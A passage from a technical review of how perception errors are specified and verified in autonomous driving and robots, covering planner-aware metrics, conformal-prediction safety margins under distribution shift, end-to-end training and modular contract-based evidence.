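| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

CenterPoint produced more false tracks than AB3DMOT but, by this measure, would have caused a third less needless braking. BEVFusion did far better than both on false objects but worst on missed ones. All three ran with the same confidence threshold, which isn't equivalent across them, so other settings could change the ranking. Across both datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error.

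FSR values are not always realistic losses of speed. The largest for a single false object was 200 m/s (720 km/h), which is more speed than any car could lose. One reason is that the average deceleration leaves out frames that require no braking, while the duration it is multiplied by includes them. A false object that lasts 10 s and calls for braking at 2 m/s² during only one of those seconds therefore scores 20 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

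The filter is also very permissive. It ignores lanes and road boundaries, and about 90% of the missed cars in nuScenes with a critical MDR were not in the ego vehicle's path. Half of them were more than 20 m to the side. A stricter filter kept only 303 of 12,446 missed tracks. The method also treats an object as missed if its reported centre is more than 2 m from the true one, so a 1.9 m error is ignored while a 2.1 m error can receive the highest score. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

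In one of their scenes, perception missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for 38 frames. The miss received the worst possible braking score, the cap of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change at 0.5 m/s² would have been enough to avoid the vehicle. The late detection may therefore be manageable for a planner that can change lanes there, but not for one that can only brake. Leaving the planner out of the score makes perception systems easier to compare, but it also removes the information needed to determine what a particular planner requires.

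### Working back from a limit on the whole system

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, keep the planner and derive a module's requirement from it. They start with a limit for the complete system: the cost $C$ of its output, such as how close a trajectory comes to other vehicles, may exceed $c$ with a probability below $\alpha$. This becomes

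$$\sum_z \sum_l P(C>c \mid l,z)\,P(l\mid z)\,P(z) < \alpha.$$

Here $z$ is the type of situation, and $l$ describes the module's output, such as whether its error is large and how much uncertainty it reports. Engineers measure the first factor by running the planner and estimate $P(z)$ from representative data. The remaining factor, $P(l\mid z)$, is the requirement on the module.

Suppose the planner comes too close to another vehicle with these probabilities:

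| Other vehicle | Share of situations | With a small perception error | With a large perception error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 10% | 1% | 30% |
| Far | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |

If the overall limit is 1%, and large errors occur with probability $q_n$ for near vehicles and $q_f$ for far ones, the inequality becomes

$$0.029\,q_n + 0.0081\,q_f < 0.0081.$$

If a perception module makes large errors in half of the situations with far vehicles, it is allowed to make them in at most 14% of those with near vehicles. If it lowers the rate for far vehicles to 20%, the limit for near ones rises to 22%. The perception team can test this requirement on labelled data without anyone having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

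Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to a driving system, using 12,452 data points from nuScenes. The module predicted where the nearest vehicle would go and gave an uncertainty estimate. One planner kept farther from that vehicle when uncertainty was high. When the researchers judged trajectories only by distance to other vehicles, the requirement allowed high uncertainty often, but when they also counted progress, comfort and lane keeping, it did so only rarely. A second planner, which concentrated on lane keeping when uncertainty rose, worked best at a medium level of uncertainty. The module and data were the same throughout, so a team can't write the requirement until it has decided what counts as a good trajectory.

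Another case study used camera recordings from a Boeing aircraft to examine a system that warns pilots of vehicles on the runway before landing. A simple tracker that trusted each detection's confidence value did much worse when those values were wrong. Two trackers that used the average and spread of recent confidence values tolerated these errors better. Changing the software that receives the perception data is sometimes the easiest way to meet a perception requirement.

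Their second method searches for every input error the system can tolerate:

$$S = \{\epsilon \mid \mathbb{E}_x[C(f(p_\epsilon(x)))] < c\}.$$

Here $f$ is the whole chain of modules, and $p_\epsilon(x)$ is the input $x$ with an error of size $\epsilon$ added. For the runway system, $\epsilon$ was a change in the brightness of every pixel. Eleven levels of $\epsilon$ were tested, each with 15 samples of recorded landings, and a curve with a margin of uncertainty was fitted to the results. A level belonged to the set $S$ only if the average cost was below the limit with 90% probability, so a larger $S$ means a more robust design. For missed vehicles, the limit was a miss rate of 0.45.

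If $\epsilon$ were an error in reported distance, $S$ would be close to what a planner's engineers want to know, except that its condition concerns an average over all situations. If 99 of 100 encounters resemble the first two rows of the braking table and one resembles the last, a 5 m error has a low average cost and may belong to $S$, even though the car crashes once in 100 encounters. Deglurkar and colleagues note that other statistics could replace the average. A stricter statistic would help with rare crashes, but the search would still be difficult for changing labels and gaps in tracks, which take many parameters to describe.

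### When perception reports in words

Some robots do not produce a list of objects with distances and speeds. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, now serve as perception modules. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, can describe objects outside a predefined list of classes. A task planner, often another language model, then turns the description into steps such as fetching a cup.

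Suppose the description is "There is a cup near the stove." It doesn't specify how near the cup is, whether the stove is on, or how old the image is. "A mug stands by the hob" means the same to most people, but a language model may produce a different plan from it. Kim and colleagues list weak spatial grounding among the known faults of these models, meaning that a phrase such as "left of the sink" may not match the real position. The models also describe objects that aren't there and estimate their own uncertainty poorly.

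Testing a set of sentences is a poor substitute for testing an input range, because the model can always generate a new sentence. Generated images are no easier to test, since they have no vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues propose that the perception module fill in a structured description of objects, properties and relations, which they call a symbolic world model. Its contract would define the vocabulary, units and coordinates, the time for which each statement holds, the statement's uncertainty and supporting evidence, and what the module outputs when something is unknown. Engineers can give a planner a rule for a stove whose state is unknown, but the planner cannot detect that a confident "off" is wrong.

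With a fixed vocabulary, the tested input range becomes the set of facts, combinations of facts and changes that the tests covered. Ten objects and five relations, such as "on" or "inside", give 450 possible facts. These facts could produce up to $2^{450}$ scenes, which is too many to test. Each pair of facts has four possible combinations of true and false, which gives about 404,000 combinations in total, and a simulator could cover many of these. Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring coverage over objects, relations and transitions, and testing more heavily near the limits of the contract. Their paper is a research agenda, so whether such coverage predicts safe behaviour is still an open question.

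The small *PRISM* benchmark gives reason for caution about defining a perception requirement by a simple count of missing objects. Its planner coped well when the simulator randomly removed a fifth of the objects, but did worse when a real vision-language model served as the perception module. Such a count would have treated incomplete object lists as covered by the random-removal tests, even though those tests did not reproduce the model's errors.

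Structure also moves part of the problem into the translation from image to facts. If a cup stands on a shelf above the stove and the module outputs "cup on stove", the statement is wrong even though it has the right format and uses only permitted words. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to verify that each translation step preserves objects, relations and uncertainty. That can work between two symbolic formats, but to check the first step, from image to facts, engineers must again compare outputs with labels. The module also can't report a wet floor if its vocabulary has no word for it.

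### Training perception and planning together

Advocates of end-to-end training would rather not write the requirement, because any hand-designed interface discards information and its designers have to guess what the planner will need. An object list may have no place for floodwater, an officer's hand signal or a pedestrian who is looking at her phone. If developers train perception and planning together on the final driving behaviour, the perception part can learn to pass on whatever improves the driving. Training then penalises an error that causes a collision much more than one that doesn't affect the trajectory. Planner-aware metrics are meant to recover this weighting afterwards.

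In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea on a large scale. For every training scene, they simulated 8,192 possible trajectories and recorded results such as whether the car collided, left the road or made progress. The network learned which trajectories lead to which results. When it drives, it generates 60 trajectories aimed at good results, and a selector picks one.

They tested the system on NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 12,000 test scenes from recorded traffic. Its score is

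$$NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12},$$

where $NC$ stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $EP$ for progress, $TTC$ for keeping enough time to a possible collision, and $C$ for comfort. FlowR2A scored 92.8 out of 100. Transfuser, an older end-to-end system with the same perception architecture, scored 84.0. On the collision component alone, the score rose from 97.7 to 98.8, which roughly halves the shortfall. Several parts of the design changed at once, but the result supports the claim that training on consequences can improve driving without a new perception architecture.

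The published comparison doesn't establish that end-to-end systems are safer than modular ones, because it includes only end-to-end systems. A collision score of 98.8 means that the car was at fault in a collision in at least 1.2% of the scenes, or more than 140 of them, and each scene lasts only four seconds. Many scenes probably require little perception. In the second version of the benchmark, a baseline called Ego Status MLP, which as its name suggests works from the car's own state, still scored 93.1 on collisions.

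#### Missed objects without an object list

Li and colleagues show four typical failures. In one, the car hit a vehicle that came into view partway through the trajectory. According to the paper, the perception encoder missed that vehicle. In another, the selector chose an unsafe trajectory although safe ones were available. They conclude that perception coverage and the selector are the main limits on the system's performance.

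Four chosen examples can't show how often each failure occurs. The cause of the missed-vehicle failure is also unclear, because the benchmark fixes the trajectory for four seconds. If the vehicle was still hidden when the system made its plan, no detector could have found it, and the system's mistake was not allowing for hidden traffic. Still, nothing in the paper suggests that joint training has solved missed detections.

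A specification was still needed, because people had to write the rewards. When Li and colleagues asked only for trajectories with high rewards, the system drove aggressively and sacrificed safety for progress. They labelled near-collisions and road departures with values for each moment instead of yes or no, and the $TTC$ score for single trajectories rose from 88.8 to 94.9. A mistake in a reward can also be as hard to notice as a missing line in a contract. For example, the simulator's road map had gaps between neighbouring areas, so it sometimes marked a car as off the road when it wasn't, and the network trained on those labels too.

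#### What engineers can still check

After the Tempe crash, investigators could see how Uber's software had changed its labels and predicted paths for the woman because it had recorded them. Goyal and colleagues could compare perception with control in 62 simulated crashes because the driving network output its estimates of the other cars. An end-to-end system without such outputs gives engineers only sensor data, a trajectory and internal values with no agreed meaning. They can't check those values against a planner's assumption, and a plausibility monitor has no object list to examine.

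Many end-to-end systems output objects. FlowR2A is trained partly to detect other road users and label the road, so engineers can look at its detections. But the part that generates trajectories uses the network's internal features, which contain more than the detections do. The trajectory may therefore fail to account for a vehicle that has a correct box, and the features may contain information about a vehicle that has no box. In a modular system, the planner receives only a list of objects from perception, so a proof about that list covers all the information perception gives it.

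Kim and colleagues add that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so a network trains on few of the cases that matter most. They call for separate safety mechanisms that the main model can't bypass. Their position paper relies more on argument than measurement, but Li and colleagues also say that practical use of their own system would require independent monitoring and human oversight.

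A separate lidar detector, like the one in *Perception Simplex*, could do such monitoring without the network's object list. It could check whether the chosen trajectory runs into an obstacle and brake if it does. Engineers would have to write a requirement for the detector, including the height of the obstacles it must find and how far away it must find them. This is much easier than specifying everything a planner might need, because the detector only has to support the decision whether to brake, and the braking distance determines how early that decision must be made.

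## Whether measured error rates hold once the planner acts on them

A perception module may meet its requirement on thousands of recorded drives, but the robot won't repeat those drives. Its planner decides where it goes, and therefore what its sensors record next. An error rate measured on recordings can mislead engineers in two ways. The errors may come in long runs, which an average hides, and the planner may take the robot to places that are rare in the recordings and where perception works badly.

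### Misses that come in runs

Suppose perception misses an object in 2% of frames, and the planner fails after four consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the probability that perception misses the object in four given frames is

$$0.02^4 = 0.00000016.$$

If another miss follows each miss with probability 0.8, it is

$$0.02 \times 0.8^3 = 0.01024,$$

which is 64,000 times larger.

Two detectors with 98% recall, running at ten frames a second, each miss about 720 frames in an hour of watching one object. The detector whose misses are independent has a gap of four or more frames about once in 177 hours, while the one whose misses are clustered has about 74 such gaps every hour.

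Whether errors cluster depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, gives the example of a detector that puts an oncoming car in the wrong place. If rain or snow causes the errors, engineers can treat them as independent for as long as the weather lasts. If the car's reflective surface causes them, the same problem recurs in every frame.

Making a planner tolerate longer runs of missed detections helps much less when one miss makes another more likely. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At a miss rate of 2%, the probability of 14 misses in a row is about $10^{-24}$ if misses are independent, but about 1 in 900 if each miss leads to another with probability 0.8.

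The car-following experiments in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also showed that the length of gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection did. Even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

Engineers can measure how much misses cluster by counting how often one miss follows another in recorded sequences, and can use the result to calculate system risk. But this count also depends on how the recording vehicle moved. If a car's surface causes misses from only one angle, a recording vehicle that overtakes the car soon leaves that angle, but a vehicle whose planner keeps it at a constant distance behind the car may stay at that angle for a minute.

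### Views that are rare in the recordings

Suppose a detector misses 1% of obstacles from ordinary viewpoints and 20% from close, oblique ones. If 2% of the recorded frames come from close, oblique viewpoints, the measured miss rate is about 1.4%. A planner that passes close to obstacles might spend 30% of its time at such viewpoints, which would raise the same detector's miss rate to 6.7%.

A planner's choices can take a robot to places where its perception errors were never measured. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*, and point out that even correcting for perception errors can cause it. Suppose engineers drive a robot around, measure its errors and enlarge the reported obstacles to compensate. The planner then takes wider turns around the obstacles, so the robot sees them from places the measurements didn't cover.

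### From past errors to a safety margin

Many recent attempts to deal with this problem use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. Engineers collect $N$ errors on calibration data, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the $k$-th as the bound, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean "round up", and $\alpha$ is the accepted probability that the next error exceeds the bound.

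The method requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, but it needs no model of the network and no assumption about how the errors are distributed. With 99 calibration errors and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is 90. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list, so with probability 90% it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. For $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the method gives no finite bound with fewer than 999 calibration errors.

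The planner can use the bound as a margin by adding it to every side of each reported box. With a bound of 0.30 m, two people 2 m apart leave a gap of 1.4 m, which is wide enough for a robot 1 m across. A bound of 0.60 m leaves only 0.8 m, so the robot has to wait or find another way.

A new plan can break exchangeability. If the robot takes a route on which perception makes larger errors, the next error is more likely to fall near the top of the list than the bottom. The 90% bound may then hold much less than 90% of the time, without any sign of this in the calculation.

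### Calibrating for every viewpoint

Dixit and colleagues make the bound independent of the route. For each calibration room, they find the smallest margin by which the boxes must be enlarged to cover every visible obstacle from every position the planner could use (in practice, a fixed set of sampled positions). Conformal prediction then gives a margin that, with the chosen probability, is large enough for a new room, whichever of these positions the robot visits. Because each room contributes only one number, errors that cluster within a room don't affect the guarantee.

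For a target of 85% safe rooms, Dixit and colleagues had to enlarge the boxes around detected obstacles by 0.73 m on each side, while a calibration that averaged over positions gave a margin of 0.02 m. With the larger margin, a chair 0.5 m wide becomes almost 2 m wide. To keep the robot from getting stuck, the software combines successive views and treats a spot as occupied only if it lies inside the enlarged boxes from every view so far. This is safe in any room where the margin is large enough for the boxes from each view to cover the real obstacles.

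In a test of both margins, a four-legged robot had to cross a room with four to eight chairs, in 30 different layouts. The robot stayed safe in 90% of layouts with the larger margin and hit a chair in half of them with the smaller one. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. The 90% figure is less certain, because three failures in 30 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 24%, at 95% confidence.

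The guarantee holds in real rooms only if the simulated rooms used to set the margin are representative of them. It also assumes that obstacles stand still, and it allows the robot to fail in 15% of rooms, which is too many for a robot working among people.

Using the same margin everywhere is also wasteful. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that uses 20 features, such as passage width and obstacle density, to choose a margin for each point on a robot's path. They then corrected all the margins by a calibrated offset. They ran 1,250 trials per method in five simulated environments with glass that the lidar often missed, hidden obstacles and errors in the robot's own position.

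| Margin | Successful runs | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | – |
| Same everywhere | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Chosen for each point | 91.5% | 4.5% |

In the simulated shopping mall, the robot's average clearance at its closest point was 0.19 m without a margin, 0.37 m with the fixed margin and 0.31 m with the learned one. With the learned margin, the robot succeeded more often than with the fixed one despite keeping less distance, apparently because it kept its distance where it was needed. But the network also set smaller margins in clutter so that the robot could get through, which would be worrying if the clutter included people.

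The learned margins don't solve the problem created by a new plan, because Kumar and colleagues still assume that calibration data and operating data are exchangeable. The network can therefore adapt only to differences between places that its data already cover.

### When people react to the plan

Dixit and colleagues can check every position in a room because the chairs stay put wherever the robot goes. Pedestrians, however, react to what a car does. If the car approaches slowly, a pedestrian may cross in front of it, and if it accelerates, she may step back. Data about her behaviour in front of the slow car are therefore not exchangeable with data about her behaviour in front of the accelerating one.

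Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address this case. Their errors are differences between a person's predicted and actual path, so the study concerns prediction, which Autoware counts as part of perception, and not missed or misplaced detections. Their method changes the plan in small steps:

1. Start with a margin $r_0$ that is known to be safe, for example 2 m, and compute a plan.
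2. Carry out the plan many times and record the largest prediction error in each run.
3. Use conformal prediction to calculate the margin $q$ that this plan would have needed.
4. Add an allowance for how much people could change their behaviour in response to the next plan.
5. Compute the next plan with the new margin and repeat.

The allowance in step 4 is the difficult part, because it depends on a plan that doesn't exist yet. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a limit $\kappa$ on the reaction. If the margin changes by 1 m, the resulting change of plan shifts a pedestrian's path by at most $\kappa$ metres. When $q$ is smaller than the current margin $r$, the smallest safe new margin is

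$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

With $r = 2$ m, $q = 1$ m and $\kappa = 0.25$, the new margin is 1.2 m. Reducing the margin by 0.8 m can shift the pedestrian by up to 0.2 m, so the planner must add 0.2 m to the original 1.0 m. A margin of only 1.0 m would leave no room for her reaction.

In one simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car whose predictor deliberately ignored this reaction. The target was for her to stay within the margin around her predicted path in 90% of runs. With the allowance, the margin shrank to about 0.78 m and the method met the target throughout. Without it, she almost never stayed within the margin in the early rounds, even though the planner recalibrated after every round. A fixed margin of about 0.54 m, calibrated only once, failed in almost every run. This is strong evidence that a new plan can invalidate an error bound, but it doesn't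 mean that the car hit her, because she left the predicted region by moving away from the car.

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. Its margin fell from 8 m to about 1 m, and it made better progress towards its goal. But none of the methods led to a collision, even those without an allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so changes in the plan had little effect on the prediction errors.

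The guarantee depends on $\kappa$, but people may not react in proportion to a change. If a driver slows down slightly, a pedestrian may cross instead of waiting, which puts her several metres from where she would have been. A $\kappa$ large enough to cover such decisions could be too large for the method, because its formula for increasing the margin works only if $\kappa$ is below 1. Engineers can estimate the sensitivity from data, but the proof requires a limit that always holds.

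Later work applies the same reasoning to other controllers. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset whenever the controller changes, because a bound calibrated with one controller isn't directly valid for the next. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in a group of robots, new margins can change how the robots behave and so invalidate the bound.

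### Bounds for changed surroundings

Surroundings can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume that the robot can observe a quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density. They train a generative network to produce typical prediction errors for each value of this quantity. While the robot runs, it measures the current value, generates a few hundred artificial errors and calculates a bound $C$ from them. It then uses

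$$C_{\text{robust}} = C + \Delta(r),$$

where $r$ limits how far the artificial errors may differ from the real ones, and $\Delta(r)$ is the extra margin this requires.

One experiment simulated a car and two other moving agents on a two-lane road in ten changed environments. The network was trained on five of them, with a coverage target of 90%. When the car planned only once, at the start, using a bound from fixed calibration data often led to collisions. Using artificial errors without the extra margin still led to some collisions. With the extra margin, the car was almost always safe and met the 90% target in all ten environments.

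Cars that kept replanning had fewer collisions even when their error bounds failed. A simulation can therefore show few collisions even though the stated error bound is wrong, so testers need to check the collision rate and the error bound separately.

The method takes up to half a second per planning step, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m. Planning alone takes 0.04 s. Rahaman and colleagues also leave changes caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work.

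### Checking an error model against new conditions

Risk calculations use a perception error model instead of a bound on the error, and engineers need to know whether that model still fits after conditions change. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a three-step check in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*.

First, they divide the robot's states into small cells, place the robot in each cell and count its estimates. They record each error probability as a range, such as 5% to 15%. A model checker then finds the worst combination of probabilities within these ranges, which gives the lowest probability, $1-\beta$, that the robot meets its requirement. Finally, they collect data in the new conditions and calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within the old ranges.

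Suppose the range for the rate of correct estimates in one cell is 85% to 95%. The true rate probably lies within that range if 90 of 100 new estimates are correct, but almost certainly doesn't if only 60 are. Peper and colleagues calculate, for each cell, the confidence that the true rate lies within its range, and take the median, $1-\gamma$. They then conclude, with confidence $1-\gamma$, that the robot is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$.

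Peper and colleagues tried the check on a simulated agent that had to come within 2 units of a target whose position it could only estimate. In four data sets from unchanged conditions, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten changed environments, it was 0.0000 every time. The check clearly separated the two groups, but the changes were large. Each shifted the estimates by at least 2.45 units, more than the 2-unit tolerance, and the agent reached the target in at most about half of its runs. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts, which engineers are most likely to overlook, because they couldn't say for certain whether those counted as changed.

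Even in unchanged conditions, the calculation guaranteed a success rate of only 58%, with a confidence of 65% to 78%, although the agent succeeded in every run. Wider ranges raise the confidence that the model still applies but lower the success rate that the model checker can guarantee.

Using the median is also a problem because nearly half of the cells could have zero confidence without changing it, and these could be the cells next to an obstacle. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data made the minimum unstable, but their theorem is meant for the most conservative version of the method.

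The ranges apply to each cell separately, so they remain valid if the planner changes its route and visits some cells more often, as long as errors are similar throughout a cell. But the model draws the random conditions afresh at every step, so it doesn't account for clustered errors, such as when a reflective car or a dark taxiway causes the same error 20 times in a row.

### Known and unknown limits on the change

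If engineers know how much conditions can change, they can keep a guarantee by accepting a larger margin or a lower probability. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a simple version of the second option. It comes from another field, but the mathematics is the same. If the change alters the probability of any event by at most $\rho$, a bound that used to hold with probability $1-\alpha$ still holds with probability at least

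$$1-\alpha-\rho.$$

A $\rho$ of 1% lowers a 90% bound to 89%, which hardly matters. But it lowers a 99.9% bound to 98.9%, which raises the permitted failure rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, 11 times as high. A guarantee about rare failures therefore needs an extremely tight limit on the change.

Engineers who know exactly how the new plan changes the data can instead give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new situation. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the difficulty of calculating such weights has limited their practical use, especially for data with many dimensions. This problem applies to camera images, which have millions of dimensions.

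When nobody knows the limit on the shift, engineers can't conclude anything definite about the new plan from the probability computed on the old data. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings of the new conditions or from similar conditions they have already seen. Engineers can also choose a generous value, but the resulting margin then rests on their judgment and isn't guaranteed to be large enough.

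Adaptive methods don't need a limit because they enlarge the margin after errors and reduce it when perception is accurate. But they guarantee only an average error rate over time, so a bound that holds 90% of the time over an hour may fail repeatedly in the few seconds when a child runs into the road.

A proof that the robot is safe whenever perception errors stay below 0.30 m still holds after any change of plan or surroundings, because it doesn't depend on how often larger errors occur. Engineers have to measure that frequency again by running the new planner with the real perception module. Until then, they need a margin large enough for errors they haven't measured, or a monitor that slows the robot down when its data look unfamiliar.

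## Whether module evidence survives updates and changes of supplier

Developers retrain perception networks often, and every new version makes different errors. If engineers have tested only the complete robot, a new network puts all their evidence in doubt. Modular verification is meant to save work by letting engineers repeat only the perception tests and keep their evidence about the planner, the brakes and the vehicle's motion.

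The simulated warehouse robot's perception module guarantees that its reports are at most 0.40 s old and overstate the clearance by at most 0.30 m. If engineers have proved that the robot keeps its distance from the worker whenever reports stay within these limits, the proof still applies to a new network whose reports are at most 0.35 s old and overstate the clearance by at most 0.20 m. Nobody has to check the controller again.

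Now suppose the new network is more accurate but slower, with reports up to 0.50 s old that overstate the clearance by at most 0.10 m. Worker and robot can approach each other at 2 m/s, so the true clearance can be up to 1.10 m less than reported, the same as under the old limits. The robot may be as safe as before, but the old proof doesn't cover a report that is 0.50 s old, so the engineers have to prove the robot safe again with the new limits.

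### Habits that the contract leaves out

A new module can meet the old contract and still make the robot unsafe. Suppose a robot must stay 0.70 m away from people, and its planner keeps 0.50 m from every reported box. The detector's contract allows boxes to be up to 0.30 m too large on each side. The old detector draws them 0.30 m too large, so the real clearance is 0.80 m and the robot passes all its tests. The new detector draws boxes that fit exactly. It gets a better score and still meets the contract, but the robot now comes within 0.50 m of people, which is less than the required 0.70 m.

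A proof would have exposed the planner's dependence on the old detector before the update, because a proof has to cover every box the contract permits, including one that fits exactly. The old detector never drew such a box, so tests with it couldn't reveal the problem. Evidence about a planner therefore still holds after a change of detector if engineers checked the planner against the whole contract. If they only ran it with the old detector, or tuned it until the complete robot behaved well, the evidence may depend on how that detector drew its boxes.

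Proofs can have the same gap. Engineers who model tracks without class labels can prove that a car stops in time without noticing that their planner needs stable labels. They may find out only after they switch to a new network whose labels keep changing, and the real car brakes too late.

### An emergency brake verified in parts

In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025) present a tool that records the evidence for each module separately and combines it into a claim about the whole system. They chose this approach partly so that engineers would have to re-test only the components that have changed. They tried the tool on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, which has to stay more than 5 m behind the vehicle ahead.

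The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and its perception module outputs the median of the three values. The radar sometimes overestimates the distance when the vehicle ahead is narrow, and the laser sometimes underestimates it in rain or snow. The camera is always slightly off. Vin and colleagues assume that the makers of the radar and laser guarantee their accuracy under certain conditions, and that the camera has no guarantee.

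| Part of the car | What its contract requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, with a vehicle at least 1.8 m wide ahead and no rain or snow | Distance correct to within 0.1 m | Assumed sensor guarantees and a proof about the median |
| Perception in all other conditions | Distance correct to within 0.1 m | Simulated tests |
| Speedometer | Correct speed | Assumed |
| Controller | Full braking when the reported distance is too short | Proof |
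| Brakes | A set loss of speed in each time step of full braking | Assumed to hold in at least 99% of drives |

The median of three numbers never lies outside the range between any two of them, so if the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 m of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera's reading. Both sensors are that accurate in 35% of the cases in the example, so the tool only needs to simulate the other 65%.

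### How the contracts combine

Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound $p$ on the share of drives in which a contract holds, and a confidence $c$ in that bound. Tests give a statistical bound, while a proof that passes an automatic checker gives $p = 1$. The engineer enters $p$ and $c$ by hand for an assumption.

When two modules work together, the share of drives in which both keep their contracts is at least

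$$p_1 + p_2 - 1,$$

with confidence $c_1c_2$. After eight hours of tests, perception kept its contract in at least 95.59% of drives, and the brakes are assumed to keep theirs in at least 99%. Perception therefore fails in at most 4.41% of drives and the brakes in at most 1%. Even if these failures never coincide, at most 5.41% of drives contain one, so the whole car meets its requirement in at least 94.59%. The formula remains valid if the modules tend to fail together, unlike a calculation that multiplies their error rates.

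Vin and colleagues also introduce an operation for joining two contracts that cover different conditions. If a share $q$ of drives falls under the first contract, the joint bound is

$$q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_2.$$

The tool draws a random scene and checks the weather and the width of the vehicle ahead. If the proof covers that scene, the tool counts it as a success without simulating it.

The next table compares the bounds for the whole car with and without the sensor guarantees, all at 99.8% confidence.

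| Minutes of testing | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2787 | 0.4912 |
| 5 | 0.7717 | 0.8759 |
| 15 | 0.8262 | 0.9327 |
| 60 | 0.9049 | 0.9310 |
| 480 | 0.9155 | 0.9459 |

The values after one minute were low because each sample took about seven seconds, so the tool had time for only about nine. They don't mean that the car was dangerous. With the guarantees, 15 minutes of testing gave a better bound than eight hours without them.

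The appendix to Vin and colleagues' paper shows that, in both versions, the tool simulated the car only to check whether perception met its contract. It combined the result with the same proof about the controller and the same assumption about the brakes. The comparison therefore measures how the sensor guarantees affect the bound. It doesn't establish that contracts beat whole-system testing, although Vin and colleagues describe the middle column as testing the system as a whole. A test that counted as failures only the drives in which the car came within 5 m of the vehicle ahead might have given a higher bound, because a car can keep its distance despite a brief perception error.

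### What the bounds take for granted

The confidence $c_1c_2$ is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning an unlucky sample in one test doesn't make an unlucky sample in the other more likely. The assumption hardly matters in this example, because two bounds that each hold with 99.9% confidence both hold with at least 99.8% confidence, however their errors are related. An error that affects all the evidence at once is a much bigger problem. If engineers test perception and brakes in the same simulator and it models wet roads incorrectly, both results may be wrong, and more simulated drives won't correct them.

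The sensor guarantees are also doubtful. In the conditions without guarantees, perception broke its contract in 197 of 3,643 simulated drives, or 5.4%. If it never did so in the 35% of cases with guarantees, the rate over all conditions should be about 3.5%. For the version without sensor guarantees, Vin and colleagues tested all conditions in the same simulated scenario, and perception broke its contract in 220 of 3,594 drives, or 6.1%. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes broke the guarantee that the proof relies on, in which case the higher bound is wrong even for the simulated car. Vin and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

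The simulation was also much simpler than real driving. Its sensors were short formulas that added errors to the true distance, and the "camera" contained no neural network. The car started from a standstill, and neither vehicle drove faster than 5.4 m/s (19 km/h). Vin and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Even in simulation, a bound of 94.59% allows the car to come too close in about one drive in 18.

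### Replacing one part of the braking system

The study never replaces a module, so the claim that updates would take less work is still an untested argument. But the structure of the evidence shows what each replacement would require.

The camera would be the easiest component to replace. The proof about the median holds whatever the camera reports, and no other proof involves the camera. Engineers would have to repeat only the simulated tests for the 65% of cases without sensor guarantees.

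When a radar comes from a new supplier, its guarantee matters more than its average accuracy. If the supplier guarantees the distance only for vehicles at least 2.0 m wide, the proof covers fewer cases and the engineers have to test the rest. A radar that is better on average but has no guarantee would leave them with no proof about perception.

A new controller needs a new proof, and it can change perception's error rate, for instance by bringing the car closer to other vehicles. The sensor guarantees remain valid because they hold in every drive that meets their conditions. But both bounds in the formula $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ must refer to the same mix of drives, so the engineers must repeat the perception tests with the new controller or show that the old results still apply.

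### Who has to show that the modules match

When one company supplies the perception module and another builds the robot, neither has all the information. The supplier knows how the network has changed, and the builder knows what the planner relies on.

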